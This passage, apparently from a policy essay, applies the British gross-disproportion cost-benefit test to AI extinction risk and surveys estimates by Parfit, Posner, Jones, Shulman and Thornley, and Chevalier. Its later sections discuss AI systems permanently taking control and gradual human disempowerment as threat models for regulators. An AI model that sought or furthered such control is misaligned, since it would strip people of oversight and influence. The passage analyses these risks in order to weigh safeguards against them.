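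Results in the wider literature are similar. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two risks that have the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person would therefore prefer a certain loss of 200 lives to a one in a million chance of losing 200 million. Of the 19 results they list on choices about lives, 13 found people more willing to accept the catastrophic option, three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

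Some exceptions matter here. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly averse to catastrophe, and so were people choosing between policies on nuclear power. Few of those people had any control over nuclear power or any experience of it. Wording also has a large effect. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% chose to gamble with 600 lives when the question described the options in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the safe option when it described them in terms of lives saved.

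Most of the studies concerned fewer than 1,000 lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered the loss of 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, and argued that it would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Rheinberger and Treich read his respondents as leaning the other way. Sunstein may be right that people neglect unlikely disasters, and people may also find it hard to feel the difference between one enormous number and another. But a regulator who overrules them for these reasons cannot then say that the higher factor reflects what the public wants.

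### Fairness can make catastrophe more likely

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risk fairly can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Later researchers illustrated the conflict with a medical dilemma. There is too little serum to protect everyone on an island from a fatal disease. A health officer can give everybody a small dose, which leaves each person with a 10% chance of dying, or give half the islanders a double dose, which leaves them with a 5% chance and the others with a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. All but one of 53 participants chose equal doses.

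With one islander from each half, and independent risks, the possible outcomes are:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doses | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Unequal doses | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% |

Equal doses make it more likely that both people die and more likely that neither does. Compared with unequal doses, they add 0.25 percentage points to the chance of two deaths and take 0.5 points from the chance of exactly one. If d(1) is the badness of one death and d(2) the badness of two, then for someone who judges the options only by how many people die, the fair option, equal doses, is better only if d(2) is less than twice d(1). Catastrophe aversion requires d(2) to be more than twice d(1), so nobody who judges this way can both prefer the fair option and be averse to catastrophe.

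One solution is to value fairness separately from the number of deaths. A health officer who dislikes large death tolls could then still choose equal doses, because fairness outweighed the slightly greater chance that both islanders would die. But the officer would have to say how much weight fairness should get.

The conflict mostly disappears when a single event would kill everyone, because the risks are not independent, each person already faces the same chance of dying, and a safeguard that lowers that chance lowers it equally for all. The conflict returns if a safeguard shifts risk from some people to others. Suppose a developer could test a dangerous system at an isolated site, where the staff would face a high risk but the rest of the world almost none. Sharing the risk equally across the world would be fairer, but it would also make extinction possible, so very few people would want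 it.

### Is extinction different in kind?

The President and Vice President of the United States do not travel together, because a single crash could leave the country without either of them. Thomas Schelling, an economist, argued that a family of four should travel together. If one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, each person's chance of survival is the same however the family divides itself up, but travelling together almost removes the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. Rheinberger and Treich use the two cases to show that people may reasonably want to avoid simultaneous deaths or to accept them. The cases differ in how the deaths would affect the survivors, and extinction would leave no survivors.

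In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history and prevent everything that might still come of it.

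If only the number of deaths counts, Parfit's ranking is wrong by a wide margin. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. For the second difference to be larger, the end of humanity must add a loss at least as bad as another 7.84 billion deaths. Extinction would then be as bad as almost 16 billion deaths, about twice the number of people who die. So anyone who shares Parfit's ranking must accept a multiplier of at least about two for extinction. The ranking alone does not require a multiplier of ten or infinity, though Parfit's reasons may support a much higher one than two.

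In a talk, Schubert (2018) treated Parfit's expectation about most people as a hypothesis to test. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public or British students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people and one that killed everyone. The researchers counted a participant as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second.

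Only about 23% of the British participants who read the plain version gave that answer. Other versions produced different results:

- When the victims were zebras instead of humans, the share was about 44%.
- When the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children, it was about 47%.
- When the question drew attention to the long-term consequences, it was about half.
- When survival would lead to a very long and much better future, it was about three-quarters.

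Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate human death and suffering and think less about the long term. The zebra and infertility versions support this, since both draw less attention to human deaths and both raise the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad. The last version suggests that many people do care about losing the future if they believe it would have been good.

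The 77% who did not see extinction as uniquely bad may still have thought it worse than its death toll. In the plain version, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. A participant who gave each of the last 1.6 billion deaths three times the weight of the others would still have found the first difference greater. The experiment therefore cannot show that most people reject extra weight for extinction, only that most did not give it enough to make the second difference greater. The share who saw extinction as uniquely bad also moved from a quarter to three-quarters depending on how the future was described, which makes it a poor basis for a fixed multiplier.

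### Which reasons survive when nobody does

Only survivors suffer grief, loss of public trust and social breakdown. These harms may raise the factor as a disaster grows from a town to a country to most of the world, but they disappear if nobody survives. A safeguard against extinction would probably also prevent some disasters just short of it, where these harms would be worst, so an appraisal should count the harms from those disasters. Aversion to many deaths at once could in principle apply to a disaster of any size, but the evidence for it is weak even at 30 deaths.

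Uncertainty does carry over, and is much greater for advanced AI than for a fuel depot. But no safeguard can reduce a probability by more than one, so if the central estimate is that it would cut the chance of extinction by 0.2, correcting for uncertainty can multiply the benefit by five at most. Lack of control also carries over, since most people could neither consent to the risk nor avoid it. The Underground study originally put the value of preventing a death there at 1.51 times the road figure, and the newer averaging method reduces that to 1.16. Multiplying 1.51 by the fivefold correction gives a factor of between seven and eight, which is within the range that British regulators already use.

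The lost future is the only reason for giving extra weight to lives lost in extinction that doesn't also apply to smaller disasters. The VPF leaves this harm out, so it belongs in L, whatever value future generations turn out to have. A regulator who included it in L and also raised the disproportion factor because extinction is so severe would be counting it twice.

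## What does the test demand when only people now alive are counted?

Present-generation valuation includes only a catastrophe's effects on people now alive, so the loss, L, is the number of them who would die multiplied by the VPF. With 8.2 billion people and a round £2 million each, extinction is a loss of £16.4 quadrillion (16,400 trillion). A safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth £16.4 billion. At a disproportion factor of ten, a developer would have to spend up to £164 billion on it.

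HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death raises the loss to £18.6 quadrillion and the limit to £186 billion. But nobody would be left after extinction to bear the financial part of that value. Counting only the human cost gives a loss of £13.9 quadrillion and a limit of £139 billion. A British inspector would naturally start from HSE's full value, but the choice between these values matters much less than the choice of probability.

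The sums are less strange when divided among the people who benefit. At HSE's value, cutting a person's chance of dying by one in a million is worth £2.26, or £22.64 with a disproportion factor of ten. The total runs to billions only because everyone in the world is at risk.

### The smallest reduction that justifies £1 billion

The formula also gives the smallest fall in probability that makes a safeguard compulsory:

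Δp = C / (DF × L)

For a safeguard that costs £1 billion, the results are:

| Whose lives count | Loss | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | £18.6 quadrillion | 1 in 18.6 million | 1 in 56 million | 1 in 186 million |
| The UK's population, about 69 million | £156 trillion | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 469,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

These are tiny changes. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, a £1 billion safeguard passes the test at a factor of ten if it removes about one part in two million of that risk. Nobody could measure such an effect. A developer who accepts that the risk is around 1% and that the safeguard noticeably reduces it has in effect conceded that the safeguard is worth £1 billion.

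Counting only British lives makes the test about 120 times harder to pass, but the required cut in risk, 1 in 1.6 million, is still very small. A ministry that considered only the national interest would therefore judge most billion-pound AI safeguards much as it would if it counted the whole world.

Applying a British value to everyone is generous by the usual standards of economics, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found few or no direct estimates for most low- and middle-income countries, so analysts usually take a value from a richer country and adjust it for income. If the VPF falls in proportion to income, the worldwide loss drops to about £4.7 quadrillion, a quarter of the original figure. A £1 billion safeguard would then need to cut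 the risk by 1 in 47 million at a factor of ten, which hardly changes what a developer has to do. Many people will dislike the idea that an extinction is less bad because some of its victims are poor, and British appraisals do not make this adjustment between rich and poor people in Britain.

### Posner's asteroids and collider

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and legal scholar, tried a similar calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and priced human extinction at $600 trillion. Parson (2007), reviewing the book in *The Big One*, explains that Posner counted six billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000.

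The $50,000 was far below the few million dollars that Posner accepted as the normal value of a life in a rich country. He argued for reducing the value by as much as a hundredfold when the probability of death was below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore very small risks. Oddly, this made an asteroid strike that killed a quarter of humanity five times as costly as one that killed everyone. Posner priced the smaller strike, which killed 1.5 billion people, at $3 quadrillion because its probability was high enough to qualify for a value of $2 million per life. In a talk reported in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he also put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, again more than extinction.

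Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the reduction persuasive. A small probability already makes the benefit small, because Δp multiplies the loss. Reducing the value of each life as well counts the small probability twice.

In what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, Posner divided annual spending on a risk by his figure for the loss to find the probability at which that spending would make sense. In 2004 the United States spent about $4 million a year looking for asteroids, which implied odds of roughly 1 in 100 million for an extinction-level strike, close to scientific estimates. For the smaller asteroid, the implied odds were about 1 in 800 million, against a real probability of about 1 in 250,000, and he concluded that the country should spend more.

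This method leaves out the most important quantity in the British test, how far the spending would reduce the risk. As Parson points out, a catastrophe that nobody can make less likely justifies no spending, however terrible it is. If a cheap measure would remove a risk completely, there is also no reason to spend the full expected loss.

His best-known example was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. A few physicists had considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner estimated that the collider was worth $400 million after construction and running costs. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, which gave an expected loss of about $500 million over ten years and reduced the project's net value to minus $100 million.

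The answer depends almost entirely on which probability Parson chose. When he recalculates the expected loss with an upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year, from scientists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, it falls to $10 million and the collider is again worth building. A conventional value of life would make that loss 40 to 100 times larger. Parson concludes that numbers this malleable are unlikely to settle the decision. The same problem arises with advanced AI, but at least some AI safeguards would pass the test under any of the disputed values. That was not true of the collider, where the only evident safeguard was to close it or sharply restrict the research.

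### Jones's estimate for AI

The most detailed attempt to price AI risk in this way is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. To limit the deaths, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones concedes that the analogy has many limitations, including that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

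His second argument is closer to the British formula. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, it is 5% to 10% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and the calculation does not show whether money can do so.

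Jones builds a model to deal with that. A typical person chooses how much to spend on safety over a period of years, at the end of which a single catastrophe either kills everyone or does not. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, x is spending on safety, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after that spending, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. More spending leaves less to consume but improves the chance of having a future. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

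s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the discounted value of remaining life divided by annual consumption. American figures put v at about 180. With low guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For a fuller answer, Jones needs to know how the risk responds to money, and there is no data on this. He assumes that

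δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The initial risk is δ₀, spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's main case, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and the danger comes after ten years. He explained in slides from August 2025 that, at this effectiveness, spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

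On these assumptions the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
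| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to future generations.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from zero to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with no spending fell to about 13%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) Stanford interview with Jones.

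In a May 2026 lecture, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited these results as evidence that large spending makes sense even for people who give no weight to future generations. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

### Are Jones's percentages too high?

The percentages are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, yet Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth only 60% of a year's GDP. The policy costs each American about $134,000 and cuts that person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The cost is four times the benefit, so the policy would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

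The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. Counting all ten years and changing nothing else reduces the best amount to spend in the main case to zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At an initial risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers AI researchers gave in a survey Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

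The original 15.8% of GDP happens to be about what the British legal test would require on Jones's assumptions with a disproportion factor of ten, because counting a tenth of the cost has the same effect on the calculation as multiplying the benefit by ten. With a factor of one, the test would require nothing.

Jones may be too pessimistic about how effective the first measures would be. On his curve, the first $10 billion spent on AI safety in the United States would cut the chance of extinction by only about one in a million. If a few cheap steps, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or securing them against theft, do much more than that, they could be worth taking even though spending a tenth of GDP would not be. Jones ended his slides with a more modest claim, that $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion. With each of 340 million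 American lives valued at $10 million, this spending breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 3,400. That would mean removing about 3% of a 1% risk, which would be difficult but not implausible.

### A programme that passes without a high factor

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask what the American government should do, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, about catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, whether from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if spread evenly. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

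Their programme costs less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money goes on pandemic defences, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that monitors waste water for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance take up to $10 billion. They expect the whole programme to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then work out the benefit:

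1. A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents about 181,500 deaths on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

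The programme passes by a wide margin even though most of these inputs are unfavourable to it. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass even if only those people were counted.

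The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. The case for the AI portion needs much less support, because on their most cautious values, $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

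They conclude that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. They advise against going much further for the sake of future generations, because voters would not accept the sacrifices and the extra measures would add little safety. They make one exception, which is that governments should also pay for measures such as refuges, to the extent that citizens are willing to fund them out of concern for the future.

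A gross disproportion test would require more spending than Shulman and Thornley's main rule. They consider a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points too expensive for the United States acting alone. But its cost is only about 1.5 times its benefit of $646 billion, which would not be grossly disproportionate under the British test. If the threshold were a factor of ten, the measure would remain compulsory up to a cost of almost $6.5 trillion. The difference may be reasonable, since their rule is for governments spending taxpayers' money, while the British duty falls on whoever creates the danger.

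### Who would pay?

In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that spending on Covid-19 or road safety shows what countries will pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing.

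Chevalier tests the point on asteroids. In 2022 an American spacecraft deliberately struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. She estimates that this and related work, which cost about $3 billion, have halved the risk of an asteroid disaster in the United States, cutting it by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Divided among 340 million Americans, the spending implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model.

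The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Chevalier's risk includes asteroids that would destroy a city, but she counts each one as killing the whole American population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But the benefits should last far longer than ten years, which would lower the implied value. The halving is also her own guess. Even so, the United States seems to spend much less on this risk than its usual value of life would justify, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

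Chevalier offers two explanations for the low public spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may want more protection but find small probabilities hard to judge. She cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not take on asteroid defence, which fits the second explanation better. In either case, low public spending is poor evidence of what the law should require from a company, because a developer chooses to build an AI system and expects to profit from it, whereas nobody creates an asteroid. The British duty makes the developer pay for safeguards even when most of the people protected live elsewhere.

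Competition between countries is harder to solve. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains AI development, other countries may respond by taking more risks, particularly those with more to gain from fast economic growth. Jones describes a similar problem between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it expects the others to race anyway and thinks it is safer than they are.

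Moving work abroad changes Δp in the formula. Suppose a rule would cut the risk from British developers by 1 in 10,000, but would also move some of the work to a less careful foreign company and so add a risk of 1 in 20,000. The net cut is 1 in 20,000, half the reduction at home. At HSE's value this is worth £930 billion to the world, so the developer would need to show that nearly all of the benefit would disappear before it could refuse a safeguard costing a few billion pounds. If the added risk abroad were larger than the reduction at home, the rule would make everyone less safe and no disproportion factor could justify it. Developers have an obvious motive to claim this, so a regulator should ask for evidence.

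### Where the value of a life stops working

Economists infer a VPF from what people pay for very small changes in risk. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives 1 in 10,000 over a year as a typical change. Few people who would pay £226 for a reduction of that size could pay 10,000 times as much, £2.26 million, to avoid certain death.

Willingness to pay must therefore rise more slowly than the risk reduction once the sums become large compared with a person's wealth. If losing each further 1% of wealth always hurts equally, the most that someone would pay is

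P = W × (1 − e^(−V × Δp / W))

where W is all the money the person could raise and V is the VPF. For someone who could raise £500,000 over a lifetime, the results are:

| Cut in the chance of dying | VPF × cut | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £2.26 | £2.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £2,264 | £2,259 |
| 1 in 100 | £22,640 | £22,100 |
| 1 in 10 | £226,400 | £182,000 |
| 1 in 2 | £1,132,000 | £448,000 |

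For small cuts, the two methods agree. Parson similarly notes that the value of a life is roughly constant for risks below about 1 in 1,000. The methods diverge sooner if people have to find the money quickly. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, estimated that society would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.44% death rate, and 41% to avoid 0.81%. If the amount had risen in proportion to the risk, the second figure would have been about 52%.

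A model of epidemic control shows the same effect. In *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues (2023) compared a constant value of life with one that declines as the risk reduction grows. Dividing their benefits by the deaths avoided shows that, compared with the constant value, the declining value made each death avoided worth about 13% less under a policy that cut the death rate by 0.2 percentage points, and about 31% less under one that cut it by 0.6 points.

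Other considerations may raise the value. In *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, Hammitt thinks the standard American value may be too high for the pandemic because the risks were large and people had lost income. He also thinks dread, uncertainty and the scale of the disaster could justify a higher one. The studies of rail passengers give little support to a premium for scale, though dread of a new and poorly understood technology may still justify one.

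The world as a whole can spend at most what it produces, roughly £90 trillion a year. At HSE's value and a factor of one, a safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 200 would justify spending about a year of world output. At a factor of ten, a cut of about 1 in 2,000 would justify the same spending. A cut of 1 in 100 would justify about two years of output at a factor of one and twenty at a factor of ten, and the world could not pay the larger sum within a decade even if it spent money on nothing else.

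Adjusting for income, as economists do for poorer countries, moves these points but does not remove them. The multiplication is sound for a safeguard that cuts the risk by one in a million, because each person would pay a few pounds. It fails for a safeguard that cuts the risk by several percentage points. A regulator then has to ask how much people can give up without causing other serious harm, since people also die when they cannot afford food or medicine.

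### What a developer could still refuse

Below those limits, a finite value bounds the duty. In an extreme case, a safeguard would consume most of the world's income to cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. At HSE's value, its benefit is less than £19,000, and a factor of ten raises the most the developer must spend to about £186,000. The developer could refuse the safeguard without arguing about the exact factor.

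The same money could prevent far more deaths from disease or from other threats to everyone's survival. Because money has competing uses like these, *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* rules out an infinite value for reducing the risk of death.

Safeguards also become easier to refuse as they accumulate. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with two measures against an engineered pandemic, each of which would halve a 1% risk of disaster on its own. Once one is in place, adding the other reduces the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point instead of half a point. An AI developer should therefore measure each safeguard's effect after allowing for the others, and the benefit of adding another could eventually become very small.

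Suppose a developer has already adopted effective tests and security measures, and a regulator proposes a further check that would cost £50 billion. At a factor of ten, the check is compulsory if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.7 million. If the developer can show that the reduction is nearer 1 in 10 billion, the benefit is under £2 million and the cost is grossly disproportionate on any factor that a British regulator has used. This would be hard to show, because distinguishing a one-in-a-million effect from a one-in-ten-billion effect takes very good evidence about the system. Under British law, the developer would have to produce that evidence.

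## How can permanent disempowerment be weighed in a test that prices deaths?

Because the VPF prices only deaths, the formula records no loss from an outcome that everybody survives. Suppose AI systems take permanent control of the world but keep everyone fed, housed and healthy. A safeguard that would cut the chance of this by 1 in 1,000 prevents no deaths, so the developer can refuse it if

C > DF × 1/1,000 × (0 × VPF) = 0

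If disempowerment kills no one, a test that prices only deaths gives no value to preventing it, so the developer can refuse any safeguard that costs anything. A higher disproportion factor doesn't help, because ten times zero is zero. Inspectors of major-hazard sites, who looked at the cost per death prevented, would have found that cost infinite and judged even a cheap safeguard grossly disproportionate.

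HSE says in its circular for those inspectors that it "is only concerned with the risks to people". The sentence contrasts people with the environment, so it does not exclude harms that leave people alive. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE also counts the benefit of avoiding evacuations, food bans and land-use restrictions, all of which limit what people can do. But these are responses to physical accidents, and section 3 of the 1974 Act protects the public only from risks to their health or safety. A court could easily decide that losing political and economic influence harms neither. Applying the test to disempowerment would therefore probably require new legislation as well as a new number.

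### What the survivors would lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Three of them use the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible, to describe failures other than dying out early:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
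- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Disempowerment by AI would usually be a flawed realization, or permanent stagnation if the AI blocked further technology. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly put things right, and "dismally" to mean that the future would contain only a small part of the value it could have had. He accepts that this requires a value judgement. Loss of human control would not by itself make a future a flawed realization, and his definition of "humanity" covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include the machines.

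In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One such future is an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Bostrom considers the other classes of existential risk of "comparable seriousness" to extinction because they could waste a similar amount of future value. A valuation that counts only the present generation leaves that value out, and by that measure people could lose far less from comfortable disempowerment than from dying.

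*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of meaningful influence as disempowerment only if there is permanently no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI, or delegating decisions to it for a time, is not enough. The permanence requirement makes the harm hard to identify even after it has begun, because a regulator can observe that people have lost influence but not that they will never recover it.

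### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize it. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on human work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that dependence.

In the economy, the process starts with wages. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers and oversight lose business to those that don't. Households then earn and spend less, and businesses increasingly produce for other AI-run businesses. People also have less reason to learn skills that they expect machines to take over.

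Culture has had a different safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their community. Once AI systems can create, select and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human believers. People may also get their news, advice and companionship from AI, and so have less influence over which ideas spread.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes AI profits and automates its police and army has less to fear from voters, strikers or soldiers who refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that fund themselves with oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what they mean.

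Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support unemployed people, those people become more dependent on a government that depends less on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could kill many people, and an appraisal can use the VPF to price those deaths. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, and an appraisal that counted income but not control could record it as a benefit.

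The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, so it shows how people might lose control but gives little idea of how likely that is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might provoke a political reaction long before governments could safely ignore one. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back will fall behind others.

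A gradual loss of human influence across society also makes Δp hard to calculate, because no single company causes it. A developer that withheld a product might lose customers to a competitor, leaving the overall risk almost unchanged. The British duty binds each duty-holder separately, so it is much better suited to the danger of one company's system taking over than to this gradual loss.

### Surveys that combine the two outcomes

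Most estimates of AI risk don't separate disempowerment from extinction. A 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked AI researchers three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answers were 5% or 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one version for an audience at Harvard.

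To turn such an answer into an expected loss, an analyst needs two more numbers:

Expected loss = p × L × (s + (1 − s) × f)

Here p is the combined probability, L is the loss from extinction, s is the share of p that is extinction, and f is the loss from disempowerment as a fraction of L. The survey gives only p. If p is 5% and L is £13.9 quadrillion, the figure based on HSE's human cost, the expected loss is £695 trillion when all of p is extinction. If only a tenth of p is extinction, and disempowerment is a tenth as bad, the expected loss falls to about £132 trillion.

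The split matters unless f is one, meaning the two outcomes are equally bad. The word "similarly" may have led respondents to think of disempowerment as being as bad as extinction, in which case they probably left out its milder forms. It is also unclear whether they would have included a permanent dictatorship run by a few people using AI, since some humans would still be in charge.

Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a 2026 survey, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population and includes a separate question about large democracies becoming authoritarian. This definition of catastrophe excludes disempowerment without deaths but includes disasters that most people would survive. An analyst pricing disempowerment separately therefore cannot take its probability from either survey.

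### What fraction of extinction?

The simplest method is to choose f directly. Bostrom's phrase "comparable seriousness" suggests a value near one, at least if the lost future counts. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* also puts life imprisonment in the same category of severity as death, because both radically reduce a person's chance of living the life they want. Life imprisonment is a reasonable comparison for a brutal AI regime, but much less so for a comfortable one, and being in the same category as death doesn't make it equally bad.

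Valuing disempowerment as a fraction of extinction has the same effect as lowering the disproportion factor. If disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction, a factor of ten for disempowerment requires the same spending as a factor of one for extinction. A regulator and a developer who agree on the factor could still disagree tenfold about what the developer must spend, if one considers disempowerment as bad as extinction and the other considers it a tenth as bad.

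Another method is to measure the lost quality of life. British researchers developed the ICECAP-A questionnaire, which scores wellbeing on five abilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* weights these by the British public's preferences, and autonomy makes up about 18% of the total. If death scores zero, a person who lost all autonomy and nothing else would lose about 18% of the value of a full life. If everyone alive lost that much, the total loss would be about £2.5 quadrillion.

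However, the questionnaire measures personal independence. *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* describes autonomy as being one's own person and not a liability to others. Someone who dresses, travels and chooses friends without help could get full marks even in a world where no human vote affects anything. AI companions might even raise the score for attachment. The 18% is therefore a guess by analogy, and applying the questionnaire strictly could give a loss of zero.

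### What would people pay to keep control?

Analysts could also value control as they value safety, by asking people what they would pay for it. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) did something similar for free elections in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. They asked 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to rate seven pairs of imaginary societies that differed in income, inequality, healthcare, social mobility and whether people could elect the government. They then used the ratings to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing elections.

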